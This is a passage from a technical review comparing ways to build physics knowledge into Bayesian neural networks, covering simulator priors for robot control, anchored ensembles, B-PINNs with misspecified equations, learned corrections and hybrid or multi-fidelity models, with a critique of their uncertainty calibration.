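The comparison with the grey-box model is clearest in a one-dimensional example with two readings of a sine wave. In Treven and colleagues' version, both methods predicted the curve accurately, but the grey-box model's intervals were much too wide away from the readings. The grey-box model used the simulator to centre its predictions and a generic prior for the uncertainty. SIM-FSVGD used the simulator for both, and its intervals were narrow. Narrow intervals were justified in this example because all the simulator's curves were sine waves too. A simulator with the wrong family of curves could produce equally narrow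 intervals in the wrong place.

### Learning to park a car

Rothfuss and colleagues then used the network to teach the car a manoeuvre by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. The car had to spin 180 degrees and park about two metres away, which usually made it drift. In each episode, the car drove for 100 time steps, a little over three seconds. The researchers then retrained the network on all the data so far and trained the controller on the network's predictions before the next episode.

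With the simulator prior, learning the task took about half as many episodes as with the data-only network, both in simulation and on the real car. With the prior, the real car ended near the target on its first attempt, and its tenth was almost perfect. With the data-only network, it did not move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth. The prior helped even though it omits tyre forces and the manoeuvre depends on skidding, probably because it predicted roughly which way the car would go. The experiment did not include the fitted simulator or the grey-box model, so it does not show whether a functional prior is the best way to use the bicycle model for control.

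When Treven and colleagues instead trained the controller on a fixed set of manually collected driving data, the simulator prior again gave the best results on the real car. A variant with a prior from the more detailed car simulation matched a data-only network trained on five times as much data.

The saving in episodes also depends on how the task rewards the car. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) repeated the parking experiment with a sparse reward, which gives the controller little guidance until the car is close to success. SIM-FSVGD learned the task in only one of five attempts on the real car. In the other four, the car ended up staying at the start. The controller succeeded when it received a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagreed. In simulation with the original, more informative reward, the bonus made little difference. The bonus could work only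 if the networks disagreed about states worth exploring, so its success is indirect evidence that their uncertainty was useful, though not that it was the right size.

### A robot that walks and handles objects

*Learning More With Less* (Hoffman, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied SIM-FSVGD to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, does not disclose how the robot's internal controller works, so nobody outside the company can write an accurate simulator. The prior came from a hand-made model that describes how the body and arm respond to velocity commands but contains no forces. Hoffman and colleagues used real data to estimate plausible ranges for the model's 24 parameters, so the prior was not fully independent of the measurements.

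In tests with three random seeds, SIM-FSVGD had a lower NLL than a data-only network at every training size. It was about level with the hand-made model with fitted parameters at 1,000 transitions (67 seconds of movement) and better from 2,000 transitions on. The fitted model did not improve with more data because 1,000 transitions were already enough to determine its 24 parameters, and its remaining error came from what its equations left out.

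Hoffman and colleagues also trained controllers on each model to make the robot's gripper follow an ellipse and a helix. With 2,000 transitions, the average distance from the ellipse was 147% larger with the data-only network than with SIM-FSVGD, and 153% larger with the fitted model. Even with 5,000 transitions, the data-only network gave larger errors than SIM-FSVGD with 1,000. SIM-FSVGD also gave better control than the fitted model at 1,000 transitions, where their NLLs were similar. An average score over test transitions evidently doesn't capture everything that matters when a controller relies on a model for many steps in a row.

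Two settings make the results harder to interpret. The gap process had a length scale of 1.0 and an output scale of 0.2, while the data-only network's generic prior had a length scale of 0.2 and an output scale of 1.0. The generic prior was therefore much rougher and looser, so some of the gain could have come from smoothing instead of physics. Testing a prior with the same smoothness but without the physics would separate the two effects. The method also used only five networks. Even five independent draws from a Gaussian posterior would estimate its standard deviation with a typical error of about a third, which is a poor basis for well-calibrated intervals.

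### Teaching the prior to an ensemble

SIM-FSVGD has to use the prior throughout training, whereas anchored ensembles convert it into a distribution over weights once, at the start. The prior can be any source of random functions, such as a low-fidelity model with randomly drawn parameters.

Ghorbanian and colleagues draw one function from the prior for each network and train the network to reproduce it at, for example, 500 inputs spread over the range of interest. All networks start from nearly the same weights, so that differences between the trained networks reflect differences between the prior functions rather than their starting weights.

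The next step calculates the covariance $\Sigma_w$ of the pre-trained weights, which records how they vary together. Finally, each network trains on the real data, with fresh noise added to the readings, while a penalty holds it near its own pre-trained weights $w_j$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\big(\tilde y_i-f_w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma^2} + (w-w_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_w^{+}\,(w-w_j).$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is a reading with the added noise. If the noise level $\sigma$ is known, the method has no separate constant for how much to trust the physics. The more the prior functions differ, the larger their covariance and the weaker the penalty.

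The covariance has a low rank because forty networks can differ from their average in at most 39 independent directions, while each network in Ghorbanian and colleagues' one-dimensional test has 1,321 weights. The low rank saves a great deal of computation, since the method never has to store or invert a matrix with 1,321 rows. However, the penalty is zero for any change of weights outside those 39 directions, whereas a true Gaussian with this covariance would forbid such changes. The networks can therefore fit data that no prior function resembles, but the penalty cannot fully keep them close to the prior where there are no readings.

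### Why the weights have to vary together

Many weights contribute to every prediction, so their correlations determine how widely the prediction varies. Suppose the height of a pendulum's swing is the sum of two weights, and in every pre-trained network they add up to 20 degrees. If one weight has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the other must vary by the same amount in the opposite direction. Drawing the two independently keeps each weight's mean and spread but raises the height's standard deviation from zero to 4.2 degrees.

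Drawing the weights independently can also make the spread too small. If 100 weights each have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 degrees if they always rise and fall together, but only 1 degree if they are drawn independently.

Ghorbanian and colleagues showed this loss with four priors, fitting 100 networks to samples from each. They then drew new weights from several distributions and examined the resulting curves. Independent Gaussians with the right means recovered the average trend but failed on a prior whose spread was about nine times larger at the ends of the range than in the middle. Matching the weights' heavier tails barely helped. A joint Gaussian that included the correlations between weights recovered both the trend and the changing spread, though not perfectly.

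The same problem appeared after training on data. In the one-dimensional test, 25 readings lay in one region and five in another, with a wide gap between them. A plain ensemble was fairly confident even inside the gap. The anchored ensemble was uncertain there when its prior allowed rapidly varying curves and more confident when its prior allowed only slowly varying ones, which is how a Bayesian method should behave. When Ghorbanian and colleagues ignored the correlations, the ensemble with the slowly varying prior fitted the readings poorly, and the one with the rapidly varying prior understated its uncertainty. Predictions also drifted away from the prior's trend beyond the last readings.

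### A composite material with a good and a bad prior

Ghorbanian and colleagues' main test uses a composite of stiff fibres in a softer matrix that deforms permanently under load. A detailed simulation takes four inputs: the share of the volume that is fibre, the fibres' stiffness and two constants describing how the matrix hardens. The network must predict five properties of the composite. The random placement of the fibres adds little noise to the composite's stiffness but much more to the share of fibres under high stress.

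The prior assumes that every property is proportional to the fibre share, plus a Gaussian process for everything else. This works well for stiffness and Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched, but poorly for the other three properties. Ghorbanian and colleagues used the training data to fit each property's slope by least squares and to choose which inputs each property's prior depends on, so the same data were used in both the prior and the final fit. With only one slope per property, this probably has little effect on the stated uncertainty, but the prior is closer to a linear regression than to independent knowledge of physics.

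The table shows the results on 50 test cases, pooled over the five properties. In distribution, the training and test inputs came from the same range and distribution. Out of distribution, the training inputs came from a different distribution, so some test cases required extrapolation. The miscalibration area measures the gap between stated and observed proportions over all interval levels, and zero is perfect. The NLL is the negative of the study's total log score, divided by 50.

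| Training data and method | RMSE | Miscalibration area | NLL per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.48 | 0.18 | 82 |
| 25 cases in distribution, anchored | 0.19 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| 50 cases in distribution, anchored | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.7 |
| 100 cases in distribution, anchored | 0.10 | 0.09 | −3.1 |
| 50 cases out of distribution, anchored | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 50 cases out of distribution, plain ensemble | 0.24 | 0.17 | 9.2 |

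In distribution, the anchored ensemble improved steadily with more data, but the study gives no score for a plain ensemble, so the value of the prior in that setting is unknown. Out of distribution, anchoring reduced RMSE by a third and nearly halved the miscalibration area. The anchored ensemble's miscalibration area was no worse out of distribution than in distribution with 50 cases, but its NLL was worse.

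The out-of-distribution results for individual properties show where the gain came from. The second column gives the mutual information between the property and the fibre share, which is zero when the two are independent and larger when one better predicts the other. The last two columns compare the anchored ensemble with the plain one.

| Property | Link to fibre share | Reduction in RMSE | Reduction in miscalibration area |
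|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson's ratio | 2.07 | 66% | 31% |
| Stiffness | 1.44 | 39% | 38% |
| Share of fibres under high stress | 0.15 | 27% | 81% |
| Hardening coefficient | 0.10 | 22% | 53% |
| Hardening exponent | 0.03 | 23% | −2% |

Accuracy improved most for the two properties that the prior describes well. It still improved by 22% to 27% for the other three, and their slopes can hardly explain those gains. This rough placebo test suggests that a good part of the improvement came from the Gaussian process, through its smoothness and its weighting of relevant inputs.

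The gains in calibration followed a different pattern. Calibration improved most for the share of highly stressed fibres, where the prior's slope is a poor guide, and did not improve for the hardening exponent. This is probably because calibration away from the data depends more on how widely the prior functions vary than on where they are centred. A plain ensemble has no prior to maintain that variation. An anchored ensemble with the same Gaussian process and a slope of zero would be a stronger baseline, and comparing against it would show how much the assumed proportionality added.

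## What happens when a wrong equation is treated as if it were data?

The priors described so far are fixed before the network is trained on measurements. A Bayesian physics-informed neural network (B-PINN) instead puts the equation in the likelihood, alongside the measurements. It checks each candidate network against the equation at chosen points and treats any violation as measurement noise. If the equation is wrong, the B-PINN counts the same error again at every point.

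### Violations as measurements

Yang, Meng and Karniadakis (2020), in *B-PINNs*, started from the physics-informed neural network (PINN), an ordinary network that learns to fit readings and an equation together. For the frictionless pendulum, a network's violation of the equation at time $t$, called the residual, is

$$r_w(t) = f_w''(t) + \omega_0^2 \sin f_w(t).$$

The modeller picks $K$ times $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and adds $K$ observations to the dataset, each recording that the residual was zero, give or take Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The posterior becomes

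$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}, r=0) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\, f_w(x_i),\,\sigma^2\big)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}\big(0;\, r_w(t_k),\,\sigma_r^2\big).$$

The original method, by Yang, Meng and Karniadakis, added observations of an equation's source term, such as a supply of heat, and assumed that sensors measured this source with a known amount of noise. The pendulum equation has no source to measure. Its added observations are zeros that come from the equation itself, so the modeller can add as many as the computer can handle.

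All the B-PINN tests used the correct equation, and the method did well when HMC sampled the posterior. In one test, with a true reaction rate of 0.7 and sensor noise of 0.1, the B-PINN estimated the rate as 0.665 ± 0.056, while an ordinary PINN overfitted and gave 0.591. In a two-dimensional test with a true rate of 1, HMC gave 1.003 ± 0.006. Mean-field variational inference gave 0.895 ± 0.003, which is 37 of its own standard deviations from the truth, so a B-PINN can be badly overconfident even when its equation is correct.

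If the equation is imprecise and the data are real, there may be no curve that satisfies both. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* notes that researchers have demonstrated PINNs mainly on problems where such a curve exists. *Physics-Informed Neural Network with Residual Correction Architecture for Hybrid Feedforward–Feedback Temperature Control*, a study of semiconductor lasers, states that when the mismatch is large, the physics term pulls training away from the best fit to the data.

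### Every extra point counts as new evidence

A real pendulum with the friction used earlier violates the frictionless equation by $-0.2\,d\theta/dt$, which reaches about 4 degrees per second squared after a release at 20 degrees. If the modeller sets $\sigma_r$ to 2 in the same units, each point added over the first six seconds roughly halves the probability of the true motion relative to a frictionless one. Twenty points reduce it by a factor of about 350,000, slightly more than the penalty for missing a real reading by five standard deviations. Forty points square that factor without any new measurements.

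A simpler example shows the effect on the stated uncertainty. Suppose the height of the swing falls in a straight line during the first few seconds, $h(t) = 20 - vt$, and the rate $v$ is the only unknown. Its true value is 1.5 degrees per second. Four readings at $t = 2$, each with a noise of 1 degree, determine $v$ with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the frictionless model the height never changes, so the equation is $dh/dt = 0$ and the residual is $-v$ at every time. If $\sigma_r = 1$ and the prior on $v$ is very wide, the estimate is on average

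$$\hat v = \frac{16}{16+K}\times 1.5, \qquad \text{with a stated standard deviation of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{16+K}}.$$

| Points $K$ | Average estimate (°/s) | Stated s.d. | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.17 | almost 0% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.09 | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | almost 0% |

Doubling the points from 10 to 20 doubles the weight of the physics relative to the readings, which moves the estimate further from the truth and narrows the interval. With 1,000 points, the posterior describes a pendulum that loses almost no height, and the true rate is 47 posterior standard deviations from the estimate.

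The modeller could instead express the same trust as a true prior, a Gaussian on $v$ centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is then 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the 95% interval has 94% coverage. Checking this prior against the equation at a thousand time points doesn't change the result, because the residual is the same at each of them. The B-PINN behaves like a prior with a scale of $\sigma_r/\sqrt{K}$, so it gives the same result only at $K = 1$.

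For any fixed set of points, the residual terms and $p(w)$ together form a prior, since neither depends on the readings. But the strength of this prior depends on $K$, which modellers usually choose for computational reasons. A flexible network needs enough points to keep it close to the equation between readings. Once the points are so close together that neighbouring residuals are nearly equal, more points increase confidence without adding information.

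Making $\sigma_r^2$ proportional to $K$ is a simple fix for the counting problem itself, because it keeps the total weight the same. An ordinary PINN does something similar when it averages the squared residuals instead of summing them.

### Can residual noise stand in for model error?

Statisticians also have a more general objection to the standard B-PINN. Wikle and colleagues argue that an analysis must include uncertainty about the model's form. They think the PINN literature often leaves out parts of a full statistical model and pays very little attention to dependent random effects, which are errors that vary together across space and time. The posterior above has no term for these errors.

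The parameter $\sigma_r$ allows for model error by letting the network violate the equation, but the usual B-PINN gives each point an independent error. Weather forecasters have long used a similar device in which errors can be correlated. In weak-constraint 4DVar, as Wikle and colleagues describe it, the forecast model's output at each step may differ from the true state by a Gaussian error, so the estimated weather can depart from an exact solution. That error has a full covariance matrix, which can include correlations between neighbouring places.

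Independent noise can absorb a systematic error only if the error is small compared with $\sigma_r/\sqrt{K}$. In the height example, with $K = 100$ points and $\sigma_r = 1$, that limit is 0.1 degrees per second, and the actual error is 1.5. To raise the limit to 1.5, the modeller would have to set $\sigma_r$ to 15, ten times the error. Independent noise can therefore absorb small errors when there are few points, but each added point lowers the limit.

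Treating the errors as correlated avoids this problem. Points with correlated errors, like readings from the same swing, count as far fewer independent points. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, even a million points count as no more than two independent ones.

### Adding a learned term to the equation

Zou, Meng and Karniadakis proposed a more direct repair in 2024, in *Correcting model misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*. They add an unknown function to the equation and train a second network to represent it. For the pendulum, the corrected equation would be

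$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \omega_0^2\sin\theta + s(t) = 0,$$

and the right answer is $s = 0.2\,d\theta/dt$, the missing friction. Both networks train together on the readings and the residuals, and the residual now includes $s$.

The correction also limits the counting effect. Suppose the height equation becomes $dh/dt + s = 0$, where $s$ is a constant with a prior standard deviation of 1.5. The points determine only the difference between $v$ and $s$, however many the modeller adds. With 1,000 points, the estimate of $v$ is 1.46 ± 0.25, very close to the estimate from the readings alone. The prior on $s$ sets how strongly the physics influences the estimate, as the gap process does in SIM-FSVGD. A correction shared by all the points is mathematically the same as correlated residual noise.

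If the correction $s$ can take any shape, it can cancel any violation of the equation, and the equation no longer constrains the prediction. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* discusses the related approach of adding a discrepancy to a simulator's output, and warns that fitting it jointly with the model's parameters can leave both undetermined. The same can happen when the correction is inside the equation. If $\omega_0$ and a free $s(t)$ are fitted together for a pendulum, many different pairs of the two could explain the same readings.

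As with the gap process, a correction that depends on velocity still applies to later swings, but one that depends on time, $s(t)$, reverts to its prior after the last reading.

### Right physics, wrong physics and corrected physics

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, compared all three cases on the same data. Their main test is a quantity $u$ that changes with time according to

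$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(t) + 1.5\,u(1-u),$$

where $f(t) = \sin(3\pi t)$ is an external source and the last term is a reaction. The training data were 40 random observations of $u$ and $f$, with noise of 0.01 and 0.05. The first model had the correct form of the reaction and estimated the coefficient. The second used $\lambda\cos u$ instead and estimated $\lambda$. This is a serious mistake, because the cosine is largest at $u = 0$, where the true reaction vanishes. The third fixed the wrong reaction at $0.2\cos u$ and added a learned correction.

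For these three runs, Zhou and colleagues used their own method, LVM-GP. It feeds random draws from a Gaussian process into a network and measures uncertainty by how much the resulting curves differ. Its weights have no distribution, so it is not a BNN. In a fourth run, they gave the corrected equation to a B-PINN.

The table gives relative errors, as percentages of the size of the true function. Zhou and colleagues computed the re-solved $u$ by solving the equation forward from the starting value with each model's learned reaction and source. The last column describes bands of two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of true values if the uncertainty is Gaussian.

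| Model | Error in $u$ | Error in reaction | Error in re-solved $u$ | Uncertainty bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | contain the errors |
| Wrong equation | 2.4% | 36.3% | 7.3% | unreliable |
| Wrong equation, corrected | 1.6% | 7.2% | 1.8% | contain the errors |
| Wrong equation, corrected, B-PINN | 1.1% | 11.1% | 1.7% | judged effective |

The wrong equation only doubled the error in $u$, because observations throughout the time window kept the curve close to the truth. When the equation had to produce the whole curve from its starting value, it raised the error more than fourfold. The correction removed almost all of that extra error. The bands for the reaction were wider with the correction than with the correct equation, as they should be, because the corrected model has to learn the reaction's form from data.

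Better data did not make the wrong equation more accurate. With 80 noise-free observations, the error in its reaction term was 42%, slightly higher than with 40 noisy ones. Its estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.2370 ± 0.0017, a margin of less than 1%, even though $\lambda$ is a coefficient in a term that should not be in the equation. Like the single diffusion rate in Fock's test, this estimate is a pseudo-true value.

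Zhou and colleagues judge the bands from plots and report no coverage percentages. They also did not run a B-PINN without the correction, so the experiment does not measure how overconfident the standard form becomes. A larger gap is the lack of a baseline trained on the data alone. Because the observations cover both $u$ and $f$, such a network could estimate the reaction by subtracting $f$ from the slope of $u$. The corrected models may have succeeded in much the same way, making little use of the cosine.

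In a second test, a substance spread along a line and reacted at a rate proportional to $u(1-u)$, but the wrong equation used $u^2$ instead. As in the first test, the errors lay inside the bands with the correct equation and with the wrong equation plus the correction. The wrong equation alone gave predictions that were far off, especially for the reaction.

### Tests on fluids with changing viscosity

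Water is a Newtonian fluid, so its viscosity does not depend on how fast it is sheared. Many other fluids thin or thicken as they flow faster, but engineers often model them with a constant viscosity. Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on two such flows.

The first was a fluid that thins as it moves through a channel. With the viscosity fixed at 0.1, the known solution gives an exact correction of $s(y) = 6.4|y|^3 - 1$, where $y$ is the distance from the centre line and the walls are at $\pm 0.5$. The error is largest in the middle of the channel, where $s = -1$ cancels the entire driving pressure, and smallest at the walls, where $s = -0.2$. From 30 noisy readings of velocity and 51 of the source term, the corrected model recovered both the velocity and $s$ to within its uncertainty bands. Independent residual noise represents an error that varies this smoothly badly.

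The second was a thickening fluid in a square box with a moving lid. The simulated data included 400 readings of each velocity component and the pressure at 6,561 grid points. Zhou and colleagues also ran Zou, Meng and Karniadakis's correction as an ensemble of PINNs.

| Model | Error in horizontal velocity | Error in vertical velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant viscosity, fitted | 9.8% | 16.3% |
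| Corrected, ensemble of PINNs | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Corrected, LVM-GP | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Both corrections reduced the errors by a factor of seven or more, even though the viscosity in the uncorrected model was fitted. No single value could represent a viscosity that varies across the box. The fitted model used LVM-GP, so it differs from the ensemble in method as well as physics.

*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) includes a data-only baseline for a similar cavity flow. Its networks are not Bayesian and learn to predict the flow across a family of conditions. A network with the correct physics had an average error of 0.66% in one velocity component and 0.93% in the other, compared with 1.77% and 1.50% for a standard network without physics. The correct physics therefore reduced error by a factor of less than three. A model with the wrong constant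 viscosity had clear systematic errors, which a learned correction reduced. These figures suggest that part of the large gain in the previous table came from removing harmful physics, and that leaving out the physics altogether might have achieved that part too.

### A damped oscillator for COVID-19

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the true equation. Linka, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for real-world nonlinear dynamical systems*, used real data for which no exact equation exists: the number of new COVID-19 cases reported worldwide on each day of 2021. Their physics model was a damped oscillator,

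$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + c\,\frac{dx}{dt} + k\,(x - x_0) = 0,$$

where $x$ is the scaled number of cases. The year had three pronounced waves, so an oscillator describes the rough pattern, but nothing about an epidemic guarantees equally spaced waves that steadily shrink. The models trained on the first 225 days and predicted the remaining 140.

The data-only BNN fitted the training window well and failed beyond it, but its intervals became very wide there, correctly indicating that the predictions were unreliable. A Bayesian fit of the oscillator alone, with three parameters and no network, fitted the training data less closely but predicted the later months well. An ordinary PINN with a suitable weight on the equation also predicted those months well. The B-PINN, which combined the network, the equation and Bayesian inference, fitted the training window well but predicted the later months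 worse than the oscillator fit or the PINN. Linka and colleagues describe these later predictions as a failure in one place and as moderate or reasonable in others.

The B-PINN's intervals were narrower than those of the data-only BNN, which Linka and colleagues take as a sign that the physics improved the predictions. Width alone cannot show this, and they report no coverage. In their oscillator-only fits, for example, the intervals narrowed as the training window grew from 150 to 275 days, even though the equation's error within that window increased.

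The B-PINN performed much better when Linka and colleagues divided the whole equation by $k$. The divided equation has the same solutions, but its residual is about 350 times smaller. If the residual noise stayed the same, this division reduced the weight of the physics by a factor of about 120,000. An error of 0.05 in $x$, the noise level they chose for the data-only network's readings, contributes about 17.5 to the original residual and 0.05 to the rescaled one. The weight a B-PINN gives its equation therefore depends on how the modeller writes the equation, as well as on the number of points.

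The original B-PINN's poor predictions are more likely to come from a sampling failure than from too much weight on a wrong equation. The large residuals may have made the posterior so steep in some directions that HMC could not explore it properly in 3,000 samples. A heavily weighted equation should have made the B-PINN behave like the oscillator-only fit, which predicted well, and should have given a similarly narrow estimate of $k$. Instead, the B-PINN's estimate was 319.4 ± 38.6, compared with 402.4 ± 1.7 for the oscillator alone, which makes the B-PINN's waves about two weeks longer. If sampling was the problem, the poor predictions are due more to the difficulty of sampling a B-PINN than to the oscillator's faults as a model of the epidemic.

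## What happens when the physics stays in the model and the network learns the rest?

In a hybrid model, a simulator or formula computes part of the prediction and a network learns what to change. A B-PINN, by contrast, uses its equation only to score the network's curve. Engineers with a working simulator can build a hybrid model without designing a new kind of prior, but they still have to decide where to attach the network, and that choice implies an assumption about where the physics is wrong.

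### Where the network attaches

The simplest hybrid is a remainder model, which adds a learned correction to the physics prediction $g(x)$:

$$f_w(x) = g(x) + r_w(x).$$

The grey-box baseline in the robot-car tests had this structure. A corrected-input model lets the network change what goes into the physics:

$$f_w(x) = g\big(T_w(x)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad f_w(x) = g\big(x, \phi_w(x)\big),$$

where $T_w(x)$ is a corrected input and $\phi_w(x)$ a parameter that varies with the situation. A multi-fidelity model gives the network the physics prediction as an extra input and lets it produce the answer:

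$$f_w(x) = F_w\big(x,\, g(x)\big).$$

At the turning point after 15 seconds, the frictionless pendulum model is 16 degrees too high, so a remainder model needs a correction of that size. A corrected-input model that can change only the time has to evaluate the physics 1.3 seconds away from the turning point, which gives the right angle for the wrong reason. If the network supplies the height of the swing instead, it only has to lower it smoothly. A corrected-input model therefore suits an engineer who knows which quantity is wrong, but it can predict only what the physics model can produce.

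### The prior that each structure implies

If the remainder has a prior with mean zero, the whole prediction has a prior centred on the physics:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_w(x)] = g(x), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}\big[f_w(x), f_w(x')\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big[r_w(x), r_w(x')\big].$$

The likelihood depends only on $y_i - g(x_i) - r_w(x_i)$, so the learned-remainder baseline described earlier is exactly a BNN with this prior. At a single input, this is the one-angle calculation with the remainder's standard deviation as the prior scale.

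That scale is fairly easy to set. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, each unit's value lies between −1 and 1, so output weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees give the remainder a standard deviation of at most $0.1\sqrt{50} \approx 0.7$ degrees.

In a corrected-input model, the freedom to depart from the physics depends on how steep the physics is. For small corrections,

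$$\mathrm{Var}[f_w(x)] \approx g'(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[T_w(x)].$$

Correcting the time by about 0.1 seconds can change the pendulum's angle by 2.1 degrees in mid-swing but by less than 0.2 degrees at a turning point, where the frictionless model is least accurate.

The usual zero-mean weight prior does not centre a multi-fidelity network's predictions on the physics model, so the network has to learn from accurate readings to follow that model.

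Whether a remainder is easier to learn than the whole depends on its shape. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, prove that remainder models need fewer parameters and fewer training cases, on the assumption that the remainder changes less steeply than the full target. For one input between $a$ and $b$, they approximate functions by straight segments with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case this takes

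$$\frac{L\,(b-a)^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

segments, where $L$ is the steepest slope. In their example, the target is $\cos x - \sin x$ and the physics supplies $\cos x$. The steepest slope falls from 1.41 to 1, which saves 29% of the segments.

The assumption can fail for the pendulum. As the real swing dies down, the frictionless model's error grows, and after about seven seconds the remainder has a larger amplitude than the pendulum's actual motion. If the readings came only from later times, the remainder would be harder for a network to learn than the motion itself.

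Some designs also limit the size of the remainder. *When the Timetable Breaks* (2026), a study of electric buses in cold weather, uses an ensemble of networks to correct a physics estimate of energy use, and caps the correction at a fixed fraction of that estimate. This stops a network from making absurd predictions in rare cold spells. But the cap is a hard constraint. If it were 20% and the physics estimate were 10 kilowatt-hours for a trip that really takes 13, no amount of data could raise the prediction above 12. The ensemble would also look confident, because every network would stop at the same limit.

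### A small aircraft with partial physics

*Exploring Efficient Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties with Differentiable Physics-Informed Machine Learning Architectures* (Oddiraju, Penumatsa and colleagues, University at Buffalo, 2025) is the most direct test of a hybrid BNN against a data-only one. It compared four models: an ordinary network, a BNN, and a corrected-input hybrid built with each. All four had five hidden layers of 200 units and were trained on 900 cases and tested on 100.

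Only the last layer of each BNN had a distribution over its weights, because fully Bayesian networks are hard to train. The researchers first trained an ordinary version of each network, then used its weights to set the prior for the Bayesian version, which they trained on the same data. This second round minimised the squared error together with the usual variational objective, so the resulting distribution is not strictly a posterior.

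Their benchmark was a wavy curve, with partial physics

$$g(x) = \frac{\sin(10\pi x)}{2x} + (x-1)^4$$

for $x$ between 0.5 and 2.5. The true function was $g$ evaluated at the shifted input $0.5 + 2\sin(\pi(x-0.5)/4)$. A network that learned this shift would make the partial physics exactly right.

The second test used flight data from a radio-controlled aeroplane in steady climb, in level flight and with varied elevator trim. The models predicted three force components from airspeed, two flow angles, aileron, rudder and throttle. The partial physics combined a simplified calculation of the flow over the wings with a propeller solver.

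| | Ordinary network | BNN | Hybrid, ordinary network | Hybrid BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | similar | similar | similar | slightly higher |
| Aircraft error | similar | similar | similar | slightly higher |
| Benchmark training time (min) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 5.5 |
| Aircraft training time (min) | 0.16 | 2 | 157 | 170 |

The study plots its errors but does not tabulate them. On the aircraft, the hybrid BNN did worse than the data-only BNN on two of the three force components and better on the sideways one. It was still more accurate than the partial physics alone. It took 85 times as long to train as the data-only BNN, so a comparison at equal compute would favour the hybrid even less.

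Oddiraju and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the aircraft result. The first is that the propeller solver predicts thrust badly, which affects the forward and vertical forces but not the sideways one and so fits the pattern across the components. The second is the way uncertainty passes through the physics.

The Bayesian part of the hybrid BNN seems partly responsible for its poor results, because bad thrust predictions cannot fully explain them. The hybrid with an ordinary network contained the same propeller solver and did about as well as the data-only models. On the benchmark, the hybrid BNN came last even though an exact correction existed.

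Oddiraju and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the output by multiplying the uncertainty of the corrected input by the slope of the physics model. This works only if the model's output curve is nearly straight over the range of plausible inputs. In the benchmark, a standard deviation of 0.05 in the corrected input would be a quarter of one wave, which is too far to treat the curve as straight.

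| Corrected input | Output s.d. from the slope | Actual output s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, on a steep part | 1.6 | about 0.7 |
| 0.55, near a trough | 0.06 | about 0.6 |

The shortcut more than doubles the uncertainty in one place and understates it about ninefold nearby. In the experiment, the hybrid BNN's predictions and uncertainty were far off at the start of the range, where the curve is steepest. The researchers then sampled complete sets of weights and ran the physics model for each one. Doing this 20 times improved the results, particularly when the network had only 10 hidden units. They kept the shortcut for the aircraft because each sample would have required another flow calculation.

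The study reports no coverage or NLL, so it does not establish whether the physics made the intervals better or worse. The large amount of data also limits what it can show about accuracy. Nine hundred evenly spread cases would put more than 50 on even the shortest wave of the benchmark, so a data-only network had little to gain from physics. In the team's earlier work on a six-rotor aircraft, which used ordinary networks and sparse data, hybrids were more accurate than either the physics or a data-only network. Repeating the Buffalo comparison with 20 or 50 training cases would be a better test of an approximate prior.

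### Learning how cheap predictions relate to accurate ones

*Multi-fidelity Bayesian Neural Networks* (Meng, Babaee and Karniadakis, 2020) developed the multi-fidelity structure for problems with many easily obtained but inaccurate results and few accurate ones. An ordinary network first learns the inaccurate results. A BNN then receives the input and that network's prediction, and learns from the accurate results how they relate to the inaccurate ones. Variational inference sets the scale of the weight prior, and HMC samples the posterior. If an equation is available, the method can also impose it as a B-PINN does.

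One test with four inputs used 25,000 approximate results that took little compute and 150 accurate ones as training data. The table gives the share of true values within two standard deviations of the predicted mean, which is ideally about 95%.

| Training data | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Accurate readings and exact cheap results | 98.1% |
| Accurate readings and noisy cheap results | 92.0% |
| Accurate readings only | 29.8% |

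The test behind this large apparent gain in calibration favored the multi-fidelity network. The low-fidelity results were the true function multiplied by 1.2, minus 0.5, so the network had to learn only a straight line. The data-only network had to find six waves along one of four inputs from 150 readings, with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Its low coverage shows that it was badly overconfident, and a better-tuned baseline might have been equally inaccurate but had uncertainty estimates that reflected its errors.

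Useful low-fidelity data can also correct a B-PINN's estimate. In another test, Meng and colleagues gave a B-PINN the correct equation, 12 readings of the solution and 10 of the source term to estimate a coefficient whose true value was 1. The estimate was 4.13 ± 0.16, more than 19 of its own standard deviations from the truth. Adding 500 low-fidelity results changed it to 1.006 ± 0.042.

The results were less decisive on real data. The researchers predicted the sea surface temperature off Massachusetts using satellite images and data from 12 measuring stations, then checked the predictions at two other stations.

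| Station | Measured (°C) | Multi-fidelity BNN | Multi-fidelity Gaussian process | Data-only BNN |
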